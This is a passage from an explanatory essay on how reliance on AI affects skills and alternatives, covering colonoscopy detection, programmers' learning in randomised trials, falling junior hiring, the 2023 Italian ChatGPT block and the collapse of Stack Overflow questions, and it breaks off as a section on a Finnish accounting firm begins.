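The calculation also treats every adenoma as equally important. Many of the extra ones that AI finds are tiny, and according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) notes that, in the Japanese data, doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and cancers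 more than twice as often. It attributes this to the green boxes drawing attention to trivial growths. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, so those in the two kinds of room might have differed in ways that the matching missed. If the letter's explanation is right, AI could leave patients worse off even if it raised the detection rate and never failed.

Few hospitals will lose AI for close to 45 per cent of their colonoscopies, and the veterans' health system has since decided to buy it for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The risk is greater when a doctor moves to a clinic without the tool. None of her new patients' colonoscopies will use AI, so they bear the whole loss in detection until she regains her skill, and no study has yet measured how long that takes.

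## Software development: beginners, junior hiring and sudden loss of the assistant

Experienced programmers who rely on AI may lose skills they no longer practise, as pilots and doctors may. Beginners in software development face two further risks. They may never become good at working without an AI assistant if they start their careers with one, and they may struggle to find a first job if employers think an assistant can do the work.

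These losses take different amounts of time to reverse. An expert who is out of practice can relearn, whereas a beginner needs teaching from the start. An employer that has stopped hiring beginners has to wait years for new experts, unless it can hire them from another employer.

Some evidence suggests that experienced programmers get less practice when they use AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that they read software documentation less often when they used AI. They also seemed to do less of the work of breaking problems into smaller parts. These self-reports can't show whether the engineers had become worse at programming without AI. The evidence about beginners is stronger because researchers can give an assistant to some of them and compare what the two groups learn.

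### What people learn when an assistant can write the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps programs written in the language Python do several things at once. All of the participants already wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Tamkin works at Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

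The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One had to display a timer while other parts of the program ran, and the other had to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half the participants could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. It was based on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas and could read and find errors in code that used it.

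The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. That is 15 per cent of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 per cent, and Anthropic's summary of the trial gives average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people also need when they supervise AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how Trio fails.

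The AI group was not significantly faster on average. All of its members finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
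| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent on the quiz. The 12 in the last three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people who had no assistant. Having AI did not prevent people from learning when they used it to understand the code. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able to begin with. The trial therefore does not show that a programmer who normally delegates everything would learn twice as much if her employer told her to ask questions.

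The trial may understate the loss for programmers who use newer tools. Only 16 of the 25 AI users with a screen recording asked the assistant to write any code, and some spent several minutes composing a single question, which made them think about the task. Coding agents, which write and test whole programs from a short instruction, require much less of this thinking, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with them. However, the trial may overstate the long-term loss, because the quiz came straight after a single session. Someone who worked with Trio for months would probably run into its errors eventually, with or without an assistant.

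Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the second pilot despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to recruit from a different platform and check screen recordings. The participants were paid online workers with a reason to finish quickly. Employees with deadlines have a similar reason, so many of them may use AI even when their employer asks them to practise without it.

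### Giving up sooner without help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for a similar effect in simpler tasks and much larger groups. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 beside the problems. In the fraction experiments, it already had the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes, the experimenters removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

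In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these last problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. The AI users also skipped more problems, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent. But Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and a person who could not do fractions could use AI to solve that many. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants.

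The second experiment removed this bias by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank, with former AI users solving 71 per cent of the problems and the others 77 per cent. Former AI users skipped 10 per cent and the others 7 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, former AI users solved 76 per cent of the problems and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent.

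How people used the assistant mattered here too. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems without the assistant, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77 per cent for people who never had the assistant. The groups had scored about the same on the initial test, so differences in ability are a less likely explanation than in the Trio trial, but motivation could still have differed.

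Participants who had asked the AI for answers had missed practice that the others got, and some seem to have become less willing to try. They had not forgotten how to add fractions, since nobody does that in fifteen minutes. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so trying brought no reward, whereas a programmer who has to deliver working software can't skip the hard parts so easily. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after removing the AI and do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

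They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Unaided work then feels harder, so people delegate more, which makes unaided work feel harder still. If this lasted outside the laboratory, people would be less likely to return to unaided work voluntarily, even where skills come back quickly. In Lambiotte's model, holdouts who gave up sooner would convert fewer people, so the benefit of AI would have to fall further before the population returned to unaided work.

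In a longer trial with about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these students did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse than the others in an exam without AI. The paper also reports that a version of the assistant designed as a tutor partly avoided the harm.

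Junior programmers also describe trading depth for speed. Most of those interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, research and trial and error. Some set rules to protect their learning. One said, "I don't use any function I haven't understood the reason for." In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of a system. Seniors may find these conversations more interesting, but without the basic questions they have fewer chances to notice that a junior has misunderstood something basic.

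### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

People also need a job to learn at work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a US payroll company, to study who still gets one. Their main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and compared employment in these groups at different ages.

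Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15 per cent when the data ended in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Software development is one of the exposed occupations, but the pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer jobs and technology firms.

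The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them than young people elsewhere. The drop in hiring matters for the training pipeline, the sequence of junior posts and supervised practice that produces experts, because a profession that stops hiring juniors never begins to train the next group. If it dismissed juniors instead, there would still be some partly trained people looking for work.

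The decline was also concentrated in occupations where a sample of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models suggests that people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Young people's employment did not show the same decline in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners but does not prove it.

### Other explanations for the gap

When an earlier version of the study appeared in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Remote work is another possible explanation, because people can do many AI-exposed jobs from home and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody can supervise in person.

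Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
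| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains a little. Adjusting for education removes about half of it, and with all three adjustments the remaining fall could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have reduced jobs for graduates. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people get from formal education. The payroll data can't separate these possibilities.

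The evidence from timing is also mixed. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and Britain from 2022, though ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that year. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. However, the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

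Hiring fewer juniors now means fewer experts later, whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether hiring will recover. If high interest rates were responsible, firms would have a reason to hire beginners again once rates fell, but if AI is responsible, they may have no such reason while the tools remain cheap and good.

### Why cutting junior posts can pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing work by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo, suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive. A firm would then have less reason to employ beginners, even if it valued experienced staff more.

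Invented figures can illustrate how this could happen. A junior developer costs her firm $80,000 a year, including the time seniors spend teaching her, and does routine work worth $70,000. Over five years of training, the firm loses $50,000 on her, which it may accept as the price of an expert who knows its systems. If an AI system can then do the same work for $10,000 a year, her work is worth only $10,000 a year to the firm, and training her costs a net $350,000 over the five years. Once trained, she can leave for a competitor that paid nothing towards her training.

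The firm would do better to cut the post and hire someone whom another firm has trained. But every firm has the same reason to do this, and if they all do, there will eventually be nobody to hire. No regulator makes software firms share the cost of training, as airlines must share the cost of pilots' practice.

Lower pay for juniors could make training them worthwhile for employers again, because juniors would bear more of the cost in return for higher earnings later. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted the number of young workers rather than their basic pay. A shortage of senior developers would also make training more valuable, but only years after firms had cut junior posts.

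### How long the shortage takes to appear

Suppose a software company employs 100 senior developers. It hires five juniors a year, each of whom trains for five years and then works as a senior for 20. Each year, five juniors become seniors and replace the five who retire. In year 1, the company stops hiring juniors because AI can do their work. In year 9, it goes back to hiring five a year. Other firms have done the same, so it can't recruit seniors from them.

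| Year | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 85 |
| 13 | 25 | 60 |
| 25 | 25 | 60 |
| 33 | 25 | 100 |

For the first five years, the decision seems harmless. The company saves on wages and still has 100 seniors, because the juniors it hired earlier are finishing their training. The shortage starts in year 6 and reaches 15 by year 8. The company then starts hiring again, but it keeps losing seniors for another five years because the new juniors are not ready until year 14. After that, they only replace the people who retire, so the number of seniors stays at 60 until year 26.

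The company could catch up faster by hiring ten juniors a year for eight years, which would bring it back to 100 seniors in year 21. But in year 13 it would have 50 juniors and only 60 seniors to teach them, more than three times as many juniors per senior as before.

A smaller cut is harder to notice. If the company hired four juniors a year instead of five, which roughly matches the gap in the payroll data, it would be only three seniors short in year 8 but 20 short in year 25.

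None of this is a problem if AI also reduces the number of seniors the company needs. If there is only enough work for 60 of them, it was right to train fewer. But the company has to decide in year 1 how many it will need in year 13, without knowing how good or how expensive AI will be by then. A company that trains fewer people because it expects AI to take over the work is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment".

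Despite the delay, the company can rebuild its senior staff while it still has seniors to teach juniors. If it hired nobody until year 25, its last senior would already have retired. The example also assumes the seniors stay in practice and juniors learn as much as they used to. If the seniors now mostly approve AI-written code and the juniors have AI write theirs, the company could have 100 people with the title of senior developer and still be unable to work without AI.

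### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT because of privacy concerns, then lifted it four weeks later. Economists used this as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries who still had access. They took their data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every public action.

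Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output, measured by releases (versions of a program published for others to install), fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile showed the fall. About 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on an average day, and the block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

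Web searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose after the block, as did use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably published less because they were busy getting around the block.

The next version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this one and reached a different conclusion. It expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users, added Spain and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. It also used broader measures of output and divided users by experience. It found no significant overall change in output, except that Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug or dealing with a request.

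Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did more. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points from an average of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect was strongest in the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave wrong answers on complex tasks, and that beginners lost time because they could not spot the errors. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. The halving of output in the first version was a change in one rare kind of event, in part of a small sample, so it is a poor measure of how much programmers depended on ChatGPT.

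Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for longer, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. They measured activity as the total number of new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes to other projects. During the block, this total fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy relative to the other countries. It fell by 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently and did not change significantly among the rest.

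The two studies disagree about beginners. The longer period does not fully explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues found an overall fall of about 8 per cent in the first week alone, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The studies also defined beginners differently, chose different comparison countries and measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much users did in a week. These measures could have moved in opposite directions if beginners worked on more days but produced less.

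Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italian users took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the block, though this could be chance. They interpret the drop as a loss of learning, but using a language in a project does not show that the developer knows it. In the Trio trial, everyone with an assistant finished both programs, yet they understood the library less well than people who worked without one.

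### Why a short interruption cannot reveal lock-in

A fall in output when a tool disappears shows that people depended on it to produce more, but not that they had lost any skill. Suppose a programmer produced 100 units of work a week before she used AI and 130 with it. If her skill is intact, losing the tool cuts her output to 100, a fall of 23 per cent. If her unaided output has sunk to 80, the fall is 38 per cent. Both are large disruptions, and we need to know her output before AI to tell which one involves lost skill. In Italy, skill loss is an unlikely explanation anyway, because ChatGPT was only four months old when the block began.

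A short interruption also leaves little time for relearning. If skills have a 48-day half-life, as Krakauer estimates, and people relearn as fast as they forget, two days of practice would restore about 3 per cent of a lost skill and four weeks about a third. In the study by Bonabi and colleagues, output was down about 8 per cent in the first week of the block, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth. Output doesn't appear to have steadily recovered or declined, but the weekly figures are too uncertain to reveal a slow trend.

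People also behave differently when they expect a tool to return. They can postpone the work they most need it for or, as some Italians did, bypass the block. No employer would hire and train juniors to cope with a few weeks without ChatGPT. If everyone believed a withdrawal was permanent, it could cause more disruption at first, because nobody could wait it out, but more recovery later, because people would have a reason to retrain and hire.

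Bonabi and colleagues say beginners' output had not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended. This may be chance rather than lasting damage, because they also report that no experience group's output in those weeks differed significantly from its level before the block.

The block was also involuntary, so it could not show what programmers would have chosen. A test of lock-in would require AI to become less useful or more expensive and stay that way, but ChatGPT came back to Italy at least as useful as before. People therefore had good reason to start using it again even if they had lost no skill.

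## Stack Overflow and the alternatives to AI: does wider use raise AI's advantage?

When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, programmers there could still ask for help on Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer programming questions. Users vote on the answers, which stay online for others with the same problem. The site received about 109,000 new questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. A programmer who lost her AI assistant today would find far fewer people answering questions there, however good her own skills were.

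Stack Overflow is more useful to each person when more people use it, so a decline in use could lead to further decline. If programmers take their questions to an AI system instead, volunteers have fewer questions to answer and fewer readers, so some stop contributing. Fewer people then discuss problems with new software in public, older answers go out of date, and other programmers have more reason to ask AI. Programming without AI would become less productive even if nobody had lost any skill.

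### The first six months after ChatGPT

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares the number of questions and answers on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023 with the numbers on four sites whose users were less likely to turn to ChatGPT. Two were mathematics sites, and the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time. The other two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

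Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 per cent relative to the other sites. The gap widened to about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of about 10 per cent, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. In raw numbers, weekly posts dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000. They had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so the six-month drop was equal to nearly three years of the earlier decline.

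Beginners' questions do not account for the drop. Relative to the comparison sites, posts from first-time posters fell by only 8 per cent, while posts from people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by a little over a fifth and those from people with more than 100 fell by about 15 per cent. The votes that posts received hardly changed. Posting fell more for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had more training data, and general annoyance with the site would not obviously produce that pattern.

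Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25 per cent a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites must also have turned to ChatGPT. But the estimate could also be too high. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of events specific to Stack Overflow.

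### How much of the fall had other causes?

Stack Overflow publishes a database that anyone can query. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives these monthly counts from that database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
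| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The exact figures depend on the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 1,442 for July 2026, but KIberblick later found 1,175. The database omits deleted questions, and users and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than these figures show.

Monthly questions fell by 47 per cent between the peak and the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused that part of the decline. According to PPC Land, the yearly total fell from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022, or about 15 per cent a year. At that rate the site would still have received about 58,000 questions in September 2026. This projection is rough, and because 2020 was unusually busy, it overstates the earlier decline and leaves less for AI to explain. Even so, the earlier trend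 accounts for very little of the difference between 58,000 and the 969 questions the site received.

Some of the older causes of Stack Overflow's decline are well known. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that programmers were turning to videos and, from around 2020, to Discord and Telegram groups, where asking questions was more relaxed. These causes acted slowly, so they do not explain a sudden break at the end of 2022.

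Moderators also went on strike from June to August 2023 over the site's policy on AI-generated content. Poleg argues in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that nobody can attribute the whole fall since 2022 to generative AI, given the strike and later policy changes. That is a fair warning about the later years, but the data from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues end before the strike began.

Other places where people ask for help have held up much better. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit communities that give advice, on subjects such as law, money and computers, with 90 hobby communities. They looked at the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a decline of more than 3.4 per cent. When they repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, they often found apparent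 effects as large as the published ones, because posting trends already differed between types of community. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18 per cent after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years.

The main estimate covers only the first half-year, and slow change on Reddit is weak evidence about a fall of 99 per cent on Stack Overflow. Evidence from the two sites suggests that AI drew people away quickly where it could supply answers they could check and where many users already had reasons to leave.

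### Fewer answerers and harder questions

Some evidence suggests that volunteers then stop answering. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) sorted Stack Overflow users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT. Established answerers, who had made at least ten posts of which at least 80 per cent were answers, answered significantly less in the following year. People who had mostly asked questions answered more, and their answers became more like ChatGPT's, but askers accepted a smaller share of them. The study has no comparison site, so the older decline could explain some of these changes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who had comparison sites, also found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. They suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people see it.

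The questions that remain are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of a sample of Python questions. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT to 7 per cent three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Easier questions declined mainly in topics that people had already discussed at length.

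Programmers have taken most of their hard questions away from Stack Overflow, as well as their easier ones. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but advanced questions are a larger share of a much smaller total. If their percentages held for the whole site, it received about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025.

Stack Overflow disputes that this is a loss of knowledge. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community wrote that 64 per cent of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also come to check AI-generated answers. The archive of roughly 24 million questions remains open, and a count of new questions does not measure how many people read old ones. For a language that changes slowly, the archive may remain useful for years to a programmer working without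 AI, but it cannot help with software released after new questions stopped.

None of these studies tested whether increasingly outdated answers then drove more people to AI. Programmers may have left because AI answered faster and more politely, and might have left even if Stack Overflow had stayed as active as it was in 2014. Even then, the site would be less useful to anyone who wanted to come back.

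### Four other ways that use could raise AI's advantage

Some gains that accompany wider use are not network effects. A better model or a lower price, for example, would benefit someone even if they were the only customer.

Someone who has worked out which tasks an AI system gets wrong, or written good instructions for it, can save colleagues hours by sharing what they know. This is a true network effect, though a local one, and it could be large in a team that talks about its work. But AI may also reduce such talk. KIberblick describes teams in which people used to record the fix for an odd fault in a shared document, whereas now five people each ask their own AI system and get five slightly different answers. *Coding Alone?*, a large study of programmers on GitHub, found that how much people produced had become less closely linked to how much they took part in public discussion and review.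 The study does not cover private conversations, where people may now exchange most of what they know about AI.

As more people use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, more suppliers find it worthwhile to build software and standards around them, and every user of an agent benefits. Economists call this an indirect network effect. In surveys by Stack Overflow, the share of respondents who use agents at work every day rose from 14 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent in 2026, according to *Agents on a leash* (2026), while the share who used no AI tools rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Google has opened a service that gives machines access to about 40 million documents, PPC Land reports, and Stack Overflow has launched a trial exchange where agents share solutions. These products show that suppliers expect agents to be important customers, but not how much more useful the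 products have made agents. Documents written for machines also aren't necessarily harder for people to read.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that conversations that used to take place in public now belong to the company whose AI system people use. If that company uses them to improve its system, the leading company gets further ahead, while its competitors have less public material to learn from. The paper doesn't measure this gain. Even if the argument is right, much of the advantage is over other AI companies. A user could be locked in to one supplier and still be free to work without AI, or could depend on AI but be free to switch suppliers.

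Competition can also pressure firms to use AI. Suppose a translation firm's cost per document is $80 without AI and $60 with it, and customers pay $100. The firm makes $20 without AI and $40 with it. Most of its competitors then adopt AI, and the price falls to $70. The firm now loses $10 on each document without AI and makes $10 with it. AI's advantage is still $20, so this is not a network effect, but the firm can no longer afford to give it up. Ordinary price competition of this kind would keep firms using AI even if every translator's skill were intact.

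These routes also differ in what happens when people leave.

| Source of the gain | Network effect? | If other users left |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how shared by colleagues | Yes, within a team or profession | The gain would fade as people forgot or moved on |
| Software built around agents | Yes, indirectly | Suppliers would gradually stop maintaining it |
| Products trained on user data | Yes, while the data are coming in | The trained model would keep most of the gain |
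| Competitors' lower prices | No | Prices could rise and give unaided firms room again |
| Better models and cheaper computing | No | The gain would largely remain |

Wider use helps AI improve, because customers' money pays for research. But the improved model stays better after those customers leave. From then on, people prefer AI because it is a better tool, which is the simplest explanation of continued use.

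### Why a correlation between use and benefit proves little

AI systems have improved as their use has spread, so the effect of better models is easy to mistake for a network effect. In the earlier worked example, AI-assisted work was worth b + nx, where b is its benefit to a lone user, x is the share of people using it and n is the network gain. Suppose n is zero. Over two years, b rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because the models improve, and x rises from 0.2 to 0.6 because people notice the improvement. A researcher who looked only at the use and value of AI-assisted work would see both rise by 0.4 and wrongly estimate n at 1, twice its value in the worked example.

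Comparing people at a single date keeps the general quality of AI constant, but frequent and infrequent users can differ in other ways. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of developers who use AI daily trust it, compared with 30 per cent of those who use it weekly. Daily users may have learned from experience when to trust AI, but they may also use it more because they trusted it from the start, or because AI does their kind of work well. Teams with many AI users differ from teams with few in the same ways.

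An experiment could separate the effect of wider use from the effect of the AI's quality. Suppose a large software company has 200 teams of ten programmers. In each team, researchers pick one person at random to have an AI assistant, then draw lots to decide whether none, three, six or all nine of that person's colleagues get it too. Everyone with the assistant uses the same version of the same model at the same price for a year. The chosen person does some tasks with AI and some without, also decided by lot, and reviewers grade the results without knowing which tasks used AI.

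If these 200 people do better AI-assisted work in teams where more colleagues have the assistant, there is a network gain. If they do worse unaided work in those teams, their colleagues' use is weakening the alternative to AI, perhaps because nobody is left who can help without it. In the second year, the researchers could take the assistant away from the colleagues only. If the gain then disappeared, it would have depended on the colleagues' current use. If it lasted, it would be something the 200 people had learned.

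The main difficulty would be keeping programmers from using AI on their own, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilot studies. The experiment would also miss anything that affects all teams alike, such as new standards or user data. To measure the value of user data, a supplier could train two copies of a model, one with the data and one without, and give both the same test. For Stack Overflow, researchers could choose 100 new software libraries and pay experts to answer every question about a random half of them. If programmers relied on AI less for those libraries, the loss of human answers would be one reason they turn to AI.

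### Similar outputs, congestion and missing answers

Wider use can also make AI-assisted work less valuable. In Doshi and Hauser's (2024) short-story experiment, AI helped the less creative writers most, as Frigerio and colleagues report, but it made the stories more alike. Meincke and co-authors (2025) likewise reported that ideas from brainstorming with ChatGPT were less varied. Each writer gains from the tool but slightly reduces its value to the others, which is the crowding described earlier. But neither experiment measured how far prices or readers' interest would fall in a real market.

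Fengming Liu, a researcher at the University of Chicago, found that answers on technical question sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT, but that the common measure of similarity was responding to longer answers. In a later study, *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026), Liu therefore counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sister sites of Stack Overflow. By 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14 per cent above its earlier trend. Their use rose by about 29 per cent relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and did not change on the third where people edited most. Liu could not observe who used AI, so the sites with more editing may have had less AI use, or their answers may simply have been worded differently.

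Congestion is a separate problem that arises when AI produces text or code faster than people can check it. Five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers generated with it because they read well but were often wrong, and they came in faster than volunteers could review them. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions, developers complain that poor AI output is spoiling code and public reference material. These developers chose to post about the problem, so their complaints do not show how common it is.

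Crowding makes it easier to stop using AI, but congestion may not. A programmer who works without it still has to read the same polluted websites and review the same careless code, without an assistant to help her sort through them.

The shrinking supply of fresh human answers could hurt AI as well, since models learned much of what they know about programming from sites like Stack Overflow. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates how heavy reliance on AI lowers human ability and the quality of data, and eventually the capability of AI itself. The simulation uses chosen values, and the degree of reliance is a fixed input, so it cannot show whether people would respond to worse AI by using it less and returning to the alternatives. Companies can also train on software manuals, code and their own users' conversations. Any harm to the models has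 not yet been enough to bring programmers back to Stack Overflow, even though its supply of new answers has almost run out. A missing answer also hurts people who search the web for it, so AI's advantage could grow even as its answers got worse.

### Where the net effect is probably positive

For routine programming in popular languages, wider use of AI has probably increased its advantage. Programmers doing this work need code that works, and that code is almost as useful to them if others write the same thing. Stack Overflow, their main public alternative, gets only a small fraction of the new questions it once did, and suppliers are adapting their products to agents. But improvements in AI itself may account for most of the advantage, and none of these studies provides a figure that could be used for n in the worked example. The evidence that wider use has weakened the alternative is stronger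 than the evidence that it has made AI more useful.

If firms adopt formats made for AI, claims handling and other office work with a correct answer could follow the same pattern, because two insurers lose nothing by sending customers the same accurate letter.

Wider use is more likely to reduce AI's advantage on balance in fiction, advertising, product ideas and other work that people value for being different. AI gives each user less of an edge as others adopt it, and someone who works without it may stand out more.

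For new or unusual software, AI has less to learn from, which favours people who can work out problems themselves, but those people also have fewer places to share what they learn. A company that depends on such software could maintain an alternative to AI by paying staff to answer questions in a public forum, where both people and AI systems can find the answers later.

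## An accounting firm that switched its automation off

When Italy blocked ChatGPT, programmers could expect to get it back, and after four weeks they did. In 2015, managers at a Finnish accounting firm permanently switched off a program that the firm's accountants had relied on for years. The accountants found they could no longer do the work themselves and had to relearn it.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied what happened at the firm in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit the researchers visited keeps accounts for other companies. They held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020: 13 at the firm, two at the company that made the program and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers had come to ask about automation in general, but three experienced accountants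 said they were struggling with tasks the old program used to do.

### What the program did

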